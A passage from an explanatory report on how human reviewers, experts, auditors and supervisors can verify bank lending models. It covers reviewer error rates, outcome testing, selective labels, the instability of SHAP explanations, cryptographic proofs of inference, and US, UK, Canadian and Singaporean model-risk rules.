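A reviewer with automation bias reverses few decisions, whether right or wrong. If such a reviewer caught only 20% of the errors in the opening example and wrongly reversed 1% of the correct decisions, they would correct 40 decisions and spoil 98. This is much less harmful than correcting 120 and spoiling 490, but the reviewer would approve the other 160 errors. A distrustful reviewer who caught 70% of the errors and wrongly reversed 15% of the correct decisions would correct 140 and spoil 1,470.

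Workload makes careful review harder. The average supplier in the trade credit experiment had over 7,000 customers. Spending five minutes a month on each would take 583 hours, the work of between three and four full-time staff. With fewer staff, reviewers have to skip or skim cases. Citigroup's trader in London, for instance, dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

Loss of skill takes longer to show. If a system handles all the routine applications, new staff may never learn what an ordinary one looks like. The clearest measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced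 and 22.4% after. Something else may also have changed between the two periods, and loan officers may not lose skill in the same way.

Some bank staff also don't understand the system they are checking. In HIIG's interviews, some employees were unsure whether their bank used fixed rules or AI. Someone who doesn't know this can't easily tell what kinds of mistakes to look for.

### Does a requirement for human review give false assurance?

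*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by technology policy researcher Ben Green, reviews 41 policies. Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse, because people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them and the promise of oversight makes it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency or the software's maker can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

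Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove people from decisions.

The design of the review makes a difference. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment on loan evaluation, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In the trade credit experiment, people also improved on a model when they had something to add.

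These results are evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't justify a policy that merely requires someone to be present. In both experiments, the lenders or officers had specific instructions and the researchers measured what happened. A bank that gives staff an "approve" button and a target of 200 files a day can't assume it will get the same benefit. Green seems right about this, and lenders can provide the evidence he demands more easily than many government agencies can, because loans produce repayment data.

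A bank can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting files with known errors among their ordinary work. With 200 planted errors and a true catch rate of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to be useful. Measuring how often reviewers wrongly reverse correct decisions takes more files, because small differences in that rate matter. With 1,000 correct files and a true reversal rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The planted errors should be rare, since reviewers who expect many errors will reverse more decisions.

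This works for mistakes such as a wrong income figure. It can't show whether a reviewer judges risk well, because nobody knows in advance whether a borderline applicant will repay. To learn that, the bank could assign borderline cases at random to review or to the system's decision alone, and compare repayment on the resulting loans. Refused applicants would still leave no repayment record, so the bank might also need to approve a small random share of them and accept some losses.

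### The legal risk of inconsistent overrides

Overrides can also create legal problems for a lender. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, mainly a private student lender that also made personal loans from 2014 to 2020 (Massachusetts Attorney General, *Assurance of Discontinuance*). The state alleged that Earnest failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and non-citizen consumers (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

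The Massachusetts case against the student loan company Earnest covered people's decisions as well as the models. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* lists manual underwriting among the practices that allegedly harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI based fair lending violations* adds that the state accused the company of failing to oversee its override processes adequately or assess them for discriminatory effects. The case also concerned "knockout rules," which Earnest applied within a three-stage algorithmic process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

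An assurance of discontinuance takes the place of a court order, so the claims against Earnest remain allegations. Massachusetts didn't need a new AI law because it relied on its existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices and on federal fair lending law (Metrey, 2025, *No AI Law?*). The settlement requires Earnest to develop and maintain a detailed governance structure (DLA Piper, 2025, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*).

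Suppose a lender's model treats two groups of applicants alike and sends 1,000 borderline applications from each to its staff. The applications carry the same risk on average, but staff approve 300 from one group and 200 from the other. Perhaps no officer intended to discriminate, but the lender still has to explain the gap of 10 percentage points, and it will struggle to do so if nobody recorded the reasons for each override. If the lender later trains a new model on those approvals, the model may learn the same pattern.

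The parental-leave mortgage carries a smaller version of this risk. The override may well have been right, since the drop in income was temporary, but another couple in the same position might have met an adviser who didn't think to ask. The bank could write down when a temporary fall in income justifies manual review, require staff to record the evidence, and compare approval rates across staff and groups of applicants. If staff keep overriding the system for the same reason, the bank can add that reason to the system's rules, so that applicants no longer depend on which adviser they see.

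## What can an expert establish by examining a model?

Reviewing one application at a time isn't enough to judge whether a lending model is sound. An expert who examines the model can compare its predictions with the outcomes of past loans, trace its outputs to its inputs, build alternative models and rerun its calculations. The expert can't answer all four verification questions with any single method: whether the data were right, whether the software computed the decision as stated, whether the model was sound and whether the decision was lawful.

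### Testing predictions against outcomes

Outcome testing, which compares a model's predictions with what borrowers later did, gives the most direct evidence of whether the model is sound. Results for separate groups of borrowers can also be evidence of whether the model is lawful. Outcome testing won't reveal that a clerk mistyped one applicant's income, or that the software applied the wrong cut-off to one person.

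Suppose a model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default when the true rate is 6%. An expert might accept a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an accurate model, and want an 80% chance of noticing an error of this size. The number of loans needed is then:

n = (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.06 × 0.94))² / (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 3,900

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Smaller errors take far more loans to detect:

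| True default rate when the model predicts 5% | Loans needed |
| --- | --- |
| 8% | about 480 |
| 6% | about 3,900 |
| 5.5% | about 15,300 |

The whole forecast period (a year, say) must have passed for all of these loans. With only 1,000 loans, the expert would miss the 6% rate about two times in three. The expert actually needs more than 3,900, because defaults tend to rise and fall together. Each region or product tested separately also needs its own 3,900 loans, and 20 separate tests would produce one false alarm on average even if the model were accurate everywhere.

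### Applicants who never got a loan

Outcome tests cover only people who got loans. This is called the selective labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 study of bail decisions. The paper also reports that testing lending models on approved applicants systematically misstates how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

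An expert can't tell from approved loans alone how many refused applicants would have repaid, however many loans there are. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants, and 5% of those borrowers default. If every applicant had received a loan, the overall default rate could have been anywhere from 3% (if all the refused applicants repaid) to 43% (if none did), whether the lender had a thousand loans or a million.

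*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much refused applicants differ from accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose all the applicants above have the same recorded characteristics, and the odds of default among the refused are between half and double those among the accepted. The refused group's default rate then lies between 2.6% and 9.5%, and the overall rate between 4.0% and 6.8%. The expert can't confirm the limit from the loan records, so they have to justify it from other knowledge.

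Mansouri also compared three models using 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Only 53,367 of these had become loans with known outcomes. Mansouri ranked the models by their average error over the worst 5% of predictions. A version of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, did best on the accepted loans. When Mansouri added estimates for the refused applicants, it came last, and a model built from many decision trees came first. These estimates are shaky because 180,903 of the applications had credit scores below 660, and nobody in that group got a loan. It is therefore safe to conclude only that the ranking on accepted loans is unreliable, not that the tree model is better.

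There are several partial remedies. One uses disagreements between decision-makers, an approach that *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) attributes to the 2017 study. Suppose a lender assigns similar applications at random to two loan officers. The stricter one approves 60%, of whom 4% default, and the more lenient one approves 80%, of whom 6% default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the default rate among the extra 20% is:

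(0.80 × 6% − 0.60 × 4%) / 0.20 = 12%

This gives no information about the 20% whom both officers refuse.

Another remedy, reject inference, predicts how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of accepted ones. It assumes that applicants with similar records behave alike, whether or not they were accepted. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik which found that this assumption holds only under narrow conditions. The assumption is most plausible when the lender refused people using only information that the expert also has. If staff refused some applicants for reasons they didn't record, accepted applicants with similar records are a poor guide to how the refused ones would have behaved.

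The most reliable remedy is to approve some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted normally.

Refusals can't explain the whole gap. Monedo had refused 18,047 people, about 31% of its other applicants. Even if all of their loans would have gone bad, the overall rate of bad loans would have been only 58%. The random sample must differ from the rest in some other way, perhaps because Monedo made those loans at a different time.

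The random sample also let Kozodoi and colleagues check other ways of testing a model. They measured how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Tests on accepted borrowers alone were typically off by 0.12. The error fell to 0.01 with a method that gives each refused applicant a probability of default based on existing knowledge, repeatedly simulates outcomes from those probabilities and averages the results. Reject inference, which adds estimated outcomes for refused applicants to the training data, did much less to improve the models themselves.

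Random approvals cost money. Suppose a lender approves 400 people it would normally refuse and lends each $10,000. If 15% default and each default costs $6,000, the lender loses $360,000, less the interest the others pay. In return, it learns the group's default rate with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The loans may also harm borrowers who can't repay them. A lender could limit the experiment to applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, but it would learn nothing about those further below it.

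Missing outcomes also limit what an expert can say about discrimination. Anyone with the lender's decisions can compare approval rates between groups, but comparing how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid is much harder, because the lender never sees whether they would have. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a measure based only on accepted applicants misses any disparity among the refused.

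### Shapley values

Many explanation methods attribute a model's output to its inputs using Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains from cooperation.

Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default 10 percentage points above that of a comparison group. The applicant's low income alone would add 3 points and their high debt alone would add 4, but together they add 10. The amount due to each depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

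| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 3 | 7 |
| Debt first | 6 | 4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. For d inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. With 10 inputs there are 512 sets for each input, and with 30 there are more than 500 million. SHAP, the usual software for this, therefore estimates the shares from samples.

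To measure how an applicant's debt affects a model's output, SHAP replaces it with other customers' debts and averages the outputs, because the model can't run without a debt figure. The result depends on which customers are used. A debt of $20,000 may raise an applicant's predicted risk compared with customers who owe $8,000, but lower it compared with customers who owe $30,000.

Shapley values describe what a model does, whether or not the model is right. If every risk estimate were half what it should be, the shares above would be 2.25 and 2.75, and nothing about them would look wrong. Shapley values can still help an expert check the data. If a large share belongs to a debt that the applicant doesn't recognise, that is the first record to check. They are less useful for checking lawfulness, because when a permitted input such as postcode stands in for race, the share is assigned to postcode.

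### When explanations disagree

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and applicants, drawing a new set of 100 comparison customers each time. With one neural network and the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important factor differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On a smaller German credit dataset, the leading factor ranked first in about 96% of runs. Rankings can change easily when several factors contribute almost equally.

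Summarising the comparison customers as a few typical profiles made SHAP's explanations much steadier, but it also moved them away from the explanations produced with the full set of customers. An expert therefore can't assume that a steady explanation is correct. Running SHAP once for each of 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. A lender has reason to run it only once per applicant, but an expert investigating one disputed refusal could easily repeat it a hundred times.

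Different methods can disagree more. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the outputs for cases similar to the applicant's. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors, but owning a home ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) found that methods sometimes even disagree about whether a factor raises or lowers the prediction.

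Other results suggest which parts of an explanation are safer to use. On Taiwanese credit card data, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest variables tended to keep their ranks from model to model, while the ranks of the others changed more. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping a numeric variable, such as age, into bands. The model's accuracy and the ranking of factors hardly changed, but the sizes of the shares changed by up to 59 times SHAP's own sampling noise. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with small changes in size and large changes in rank. An expert therefore needs to test whether both the ranks and the sizes are stable for the model in question.

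A lender could also manipulate an explanation through its choice of comparison customers. Suppose a model unlawfully charges young people more, and the applicant is 22. If most of the comparison customers are also in their early twenties, age will appear to have little effect. Hwang and colleagues cite *Fooling SHAP with stealthily biased sampling* (Laberge and others, 2023) on this weakness. An expert can guard against this manipulation by choosing the comparison customers independently.

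The broadest test of these tools on credit models comes from FinRegLab, an American nonprofit, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave identical models to seven companies that sell explanation tools, and also tested open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and used real American credit records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers asked whether each tool found factors that drove the model's output, whether the tools agreed, and whether the results were useful for explaining refusals, investigating discrimination and managing model risk.

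In all three areas, some tools found relevant information, but no tool was best at everything. A lender therefore can't assume that a tool that explains refusals well will also find discrimination. A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated searches for less discriminatory models can improve measures of fairness. Unlike an explanation, such a search gives an expert evidence that the lender could have used a fairer model.

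### Models that an expert can read

Another option is to use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. A scorecard adds up points, so the order of the inputs makes no difference and each input's contribution to the score is exact. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a prominent advocate of such interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The argument is that an explanation of an opaque model is only an approximation, and experts can't be sure it is accurate in the case they are examining.

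A simple model loses accuracy when it leaves out patterns in the data. In the example above, low income adds 3 points on its own and high debt adds 4, so a model that only sums separate effects might predict an increase of 7 points when the true figure is 10. A modeller who notices this can add a line to the scorecard that gives 3 more points for low income combined with high debt. The model is then accurate and readable, but this approach becomes impractical if hundreds of combinations matter.

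Evidence is mixed on how much performance a lender loses by using a simpler model. Kozodoi and colleagues cite research in which methods that combine many decision trees outperformed simpler ones at credit scoring. In Mansouri's comparison, a logistic regression did best on accepted loans, but the tree model did best once estimates for refused applicants were included. The loss probably varies between lenders, and a lender can measure its own by fitting both kinds of model to the same loans and comparing them on loans not used for fitting. This test also leaves out refused applicants.

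A model built with a simple method can still be unreadable. Monedo's data had 2,409 variables, and nobody could follow a scorecard with that many. A compromise is to constrain a complex model so that, for example, another missed payment can never lower the estimated risk. The expert can then rely on that property without understanding the rest of the model. One company in the FinRegLab study supplied a model with such constraints.

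### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 loan decisions wrong. They could make the same mistakes and agree about every applicant, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree about 200 of them. Whether each of those 200 people gets a loan then depends on which model the lender happened to choose. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. It arises because many models fit the data about equally well, and the final choice can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start the training.

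Equally accurate models often disagree less than they could. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined models that predict reoffending and concluded that the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes ways to identify the individuals on whom such models conflict, and connects them to the accuracy requirements of the EU's AI Act. An expert with the training data can check for conflict over a single applicant by fitting, say, 50 models of similar accuracy and counting how many would refuse the loan. If only 26 would, the lender can hardly claim that the data required a refusal.

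The lender could send such cases to a person. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested a rule for choosing them, using groups of up to 100 models. The rule gives each case a score, which is the distance between the models' average prediction and 50%, minus the amount their predictions typically move when the input changes slightly. If the average is 70% and the predictions move by 5 points, the score is 20 − 5 = 15 points. A lender that sends cases scoring below 25 to an expert would send this one.

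In a task of judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, about 40% of wrong answers went unreviewed with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models, so a lender wouldn't need to train a hundred.

None of the tests used loan decisions. A lender would also need to measure the distance from its own cut-off, such as 12%, rather than from 50%. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the expert is always right, but the experiments with loan officers and bankers give good reason to doubt this. The rule also can't catch mistakes that all the models share. If they all learned from the same selective loan records, they may agree on the wrong answer.

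An expert can also check whether disagreements between models affect final decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a suitable design from college admissions, in which each reviewer saw scores from one of two equally accurate models, assigned at random. A lender could do the same with its loan officers and compare approval rates.

### Queries, code and proofs

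What an expert can establish also depends on their level of access to the model. Law and power partly determine who gets each level, but each level has the same technical limits for everyone.

An expert who can only query the system submits invented applications and sees the results. If the system returns a risk estimate, the expert can change one input and immediately see its effect. If it returns only "approved" or "refused," the expert has to search for the point where the answer changes. Finding the lowest acceptable income between $0 and $100,000 to within $100 takes about ten queries, because each query halves the remaining range. Pairs of applications that differ only in nationality can reveal direct discrimination.

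An expert can't query a model with every combination of inputs. Ten inputs with five possible values each make about 9.8 million applications, which would take 113 days to test at one per second. A lender could also recognise the test applications and treat them differently, or change the model afterwards.

With the code and data, the expert can read the rules, rerun past decisions, test predictions against outcomes and fit rival models. Only this level of access allows a full assessment of whether the model is sound. The expert still needs evidence that the code is the version that ran, and even full access to the lender's systems will not provide outcomes for refused applicants.

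A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, even if the lender keeps the model secret. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe how such proofs work in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model that prevents the lender from changing it unnoticed. For each decision, the lender's software turns the calculation into a large set of equations and proves that the lender has a solution, without revealing it.

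The checker can verify a calculation without repeating all of it. In one common technique, the checker sends random challenges, and a false claim about a sum is overwhelmingly likely to fail one of them. A sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds of challenges.

| Question | Queries alone | Code and data | Cryptographic proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Were the data right? | No | Only by comparison with outside records | No |
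| Did the software compute the decision as stated? | Partly, by resubmitting the application | Yes, if this code is what ran | Yes, for the steps that the proof covers |
| Was the model sound? | Can reveal some faults | Yes, as far as outcomes exist | No |
| Was the decision lawful? | Can reveal some direct discrimination | Provides the most evidence | No |

A proof shows that a model's output was computed correctly, not that the model is sound. If a lender's model gives an applicant a 10% chance of default when it should give 15.5%, the lender can still produce a valid proof of the 10%. The proof is also valid if someone mistyped the applicant's income. If the proof covers only the model, it won't reveal a fault in the rule that compares the estimate with the cut-off.

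Proofs are more useful when combined with an examination. An expert could test a model thoroughly and record its fingerprint, and the lender could then prove that each later decision came from that model. Recalibration would change the fingerprint, so the lender couldn't secretly add 0.50 to everyone's log-odds. Some systems can also prove that a secret model reaches a claimed level of performance on data chosen by an auditor. An expert could then verify the result of an outcome test without seeing the model, though the result would still depend on the quality of the data.

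### What a proof costs

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one can take minutes. Most published figures are for language models, which are much larger than ordinary credit models. The figure below for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others come from Xia and colleagues. The hardware and input lengths differ, so the figures give only a rough idea of how the computation needed grows with model size.

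| Model | Parameters | Time to produce a proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | about 124 million | 22 seconds for one run |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one run on 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token, according to the vendor |

The last figure comes from a company's blog post that no independent reviewer has checked. It implies a cost per token about 20 times lower than for the 13-billion-parameter model, on newer hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold this kind of proof, and judged that the method still needed research and development. For the 13-billion-parameter model, *DiFR* (2025) reports another 986 seconds to create the commitment, although a lender that kept the same model could in principle reuse the commitment.

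A scorecard has perhaps a few dozen parameters, so a proof for one should take far less computation than any of these. Even 388 seconds might be acceptable for a mortgage decision that takes days anyway, but not for a card payment that needs approval within a second.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees or require more trust. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that commits to a calculation in about 6 milliseconds and lets the checker inspect a path through the network. Its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and include some of the model's parameters, which a lender may want to keep secret. Special processors can certify which program they ran, but the checker must trust the chip's maker. If the lender lets an expert run the model in confidence, the expert can repeat the calculation and compare the answers.

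## Which institutions have the access, skill and power to verify?

An expert needs the code to rerun a lender's calculation, and the authority to get a faulty model corrected. Whether the expert has either depends mostly on who employs them. The table compares the people who might check a lending model that a bank built for itself.

| Who | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to force a change |
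| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Everything, including versions the bank rejected | Knows this model best | Little | Can rewrite the model, usually with approval |
| Bank's validators | Code, data and outcomes | High, if the bank can hire the right people | Employed by the bank, ideally outside the lending business | Depends on their standing |
| Internal audit | The bank's records | Better at procedures than at modelling | Usually reports to the board | Can take problems to the board |
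| Outside auditors | Whatever bears on the accounts | Accounting, with modellers if needed | A separate firm, but the bank pays it | Can refuse to approve the accounts |
| Supervisor | Can demand records and question staff | Some specialists, spread over many firms | High | Can order changes and impose fines |
| Journalists and researchers | Public data, leaks, or what a lender shares | Varies widely | High, unless they rely on the lender for data | None, except through publicity |

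Outside auditors judge whether a bank's accounts are fair, so they examine the models behind its loan-loss provisions. They have little reason to notice if errors in the bank's lending model lead it to refuse 500 people who would have repaid, because the accounts contain no loans to them.

Journalists and researchers often lack a variable they need to verify decisions. US mortgage lenders have to report their applications to the government, which publishes much of the data but leaves out credit scores. A journalist can show that a lender refuses one group more often than another with similar incomes, but can't tell from these data whether credit scores explain the gap.

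### Effective challenge inside a bank

Most checking of bank models happens inside the bank. The Federal Reserve and two other US supervisors call good checking "effective challenge" in SR 26-2, the guidance they issued on 17 April 2026. They define this as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and get the model changed where necessary. The experts need the skill to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings.

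People who can spot a problem achieve little without the authority to get it fixed. At Two Sigma, which is not a bank, employees recognised the weak controls on models years before anyone fixed them.

Access isn't part of the definition, presumably because a bank's staff can normally inspect a model the bank built. Lack of access becomes the main obstacle when the model belongs to someone else, as LlamaRisk found at Aave.

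Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts a 5% default rate. Before the bank uses it, the validators assess its design, data and assumptions, and the developers' own tests. If the bank needs the model urgently, it may start using it before the validators finish, but the agencies then expect it to consider controls such as a limit on the model's use. Once enough loans have known outcomes, the validators compare those outcomes with the predictions. If 8% of borrowers have defaulted, the bank has to consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or replace the model. Internal auditors check whether the validators did their work properly and whether anyone acted on the results, but they don't normally repeat the work themselves.

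The agencies let each bank decide how large a gap should prompt action. A bank that investigates any gap of more than one percentage point will get a false alarm about one time in seven if it tests 1,000 loans, but less than one time in 250 if it tests 4,000. Validators need to understand this effect of sample size to set a sensible threshold. They also need enough standing in the bank to defend it, because the head of lending may prefer a threshold so wide that lending never has to stop.

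Where a model relies heavily on people's judgement, the agencies suggest testing that judgement against outcomes too. Zillow's manual price adjustments would have been a good candidate for this kind of test.

### Guidance without a penalty

SR 26-2 replaced guidance from April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 version with the Federal Reserve, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The new version does not cover generative AI or agents.

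The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization." In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. But the notice to banks in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

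An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its main credit model can't criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance. The examiner has to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law. Under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow guidance, so this is less of a change than it seems.

There is a good case for flexibility. Suppose a bank has 400 models and 20 validators who each work 220 days a year. If they treat every model alike, each model gets 11 days. If 40 of the models matter most and the other 360 need only a day's monitoring each, the validators can spend 101 days on each important one. Some banks may also have thought the old guidance required more than it did. In 2025, the OCC clarified that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

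The agencies also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the bank's organisational structure. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* reports the view that a bank can therefore justify using outside validators, provided they have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers. That could help a bank too small to employ its own validators. The consultancy CRA (2026) argues that a bank must be able to defend how it uses the new discretion, so it should be able to explain which of its methods count as models, which of those are material, and why it controls some more tightly than others.

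The first objection is that banks decide which of their own models are material. Under the guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. Suppose a bank with $100 billion in assets uses one model for $50 million of small loans. That is 0.05% of its assets, so the bank could reasonably treat the model as immaterial and do little more than monitor it. But if the average loan is $10,000, the bank has used the model to set terms for 5,000 borrowers and may have used it to refuse thousands more people. Fair lending law protects all of them from discrimination, but not from a model that is merely inaccurate.

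Rigour is also harder for an examiner to judge than structure. An organisation chart shows whether the validators report to the head of lending, but to judge the rigour of their work, the examiner has to understand it and perhaps repeat some of it. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model also loses a useful argument if colleagues know that ignoring the guidance carries no penalty of its own.

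The OCC also withdrew detailed guidance in April, including its handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. It said the agencies planned to ask for information about model risk and banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

It makes sense to let banks put most of their effort into the most important models. It is harder to justify letting them judge importance mainly by how much they would lose from an error, because applicants bear much of the harm when a small model goes wrong.

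### Models that banks buy

When a bank buys a model, the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. The US agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and to have its own staff or outsiders validate it. If the bank customises the model or adds an overlay, it should document and justify the change.

A bank can compare a purchased model's predictions with outcomes without seeing any code, but a small bank may have too few loans for a reliable test. It takes 3,900 loans to tell a 6% default rate from a predicted 5%, and a bank that makes 400 a year would need almost ten years to reach that number. A vendor that sells the same model to 50 such banks and can see how their loans perform would reach it after about ten weeks of lending, though everyone must then wait for the outcomes. The vendor would therefore have much better evidence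 than any of its customers, and a commercial reason to present it favourably. The banks could pool their results and pay someone independent to test the model against them, but each would still need to check that its own borrowers resembled the rest.

The best figures on how well firms understand purchased systems come from Britain. Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), appeared on 26 October. A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), gives these results:

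| | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Firms relying on deep technical understanding of the AI they built | 77% |
| Firms relying on deep technical understanding of the AI they bought | 24% |
| AI systems that came from third parties | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems that came from third parties | 53% |

Firms therefore depend most on outsiders for their most important systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for highly material third-party systems. A contract can usefully give a firm the right to audit a system or claim compensation. But an assurance is only the vendor's word, so a firm that relies on it has not verified the system.

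The survey had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed results come from the 105 that answered in full. The results describe those firms, not the whole sector. They also cover every kind of AI, and more than half of the reported systems were generative, so the gap in understanding could be smaller for credit models.

The gap also appeared in the previous survey, of 118 firms, reported in Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, nearly half of the firms using AI only partly understood it, and third parties supplied a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022. The respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since then, so the rise from a third to 39% is only a rough guide to the trend.

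A purchased system can also change after a bank has checked it. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and officials that advises the British authorities, said that vendors often introduce updates at short notice and that firms may have limited control over them (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If a vendor recalibrates a credit model, any earlier validation report describes a model that the bank no longer uses. A bank could ask for advance notice in its contract and run a fixed set of test applications through the model every day. If the model rated a test applicant at 10% yesterday and 15.5% today, the bank will know that something has changed, though not whether the change is an improvement.

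### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other supervisors have chosen different boundaries for their rules.

| | Status | Who it covers | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: SR 26-2 | Issued 17 April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Statistical and financial models, excluding generative AI and agents |
| UK: SS1/23 | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Models of all kinds, and some important rule-based calculations |
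| Canada: E-23 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Models, including AI and machine learning |
| Singapore: AI risk guidelines | Issued 7 October 2026, takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 | All financial institutions | All forms of AI |

The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, SS1/23, require a bank to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, so a supervisor who finds a problem knows whom to ask. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the authorities planned further refinements for 2026. At meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, several participants from regulated firms called SS1/23 pragmatic (Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026)). Their approval suggests that banks find the principles acceptable, but it does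 not show whether the principles make models more accurate.

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. Like its American counterparts, the guideline calls for institutions to do more checking of riskier models, but it has no equivalent of the $30 billion threshold.

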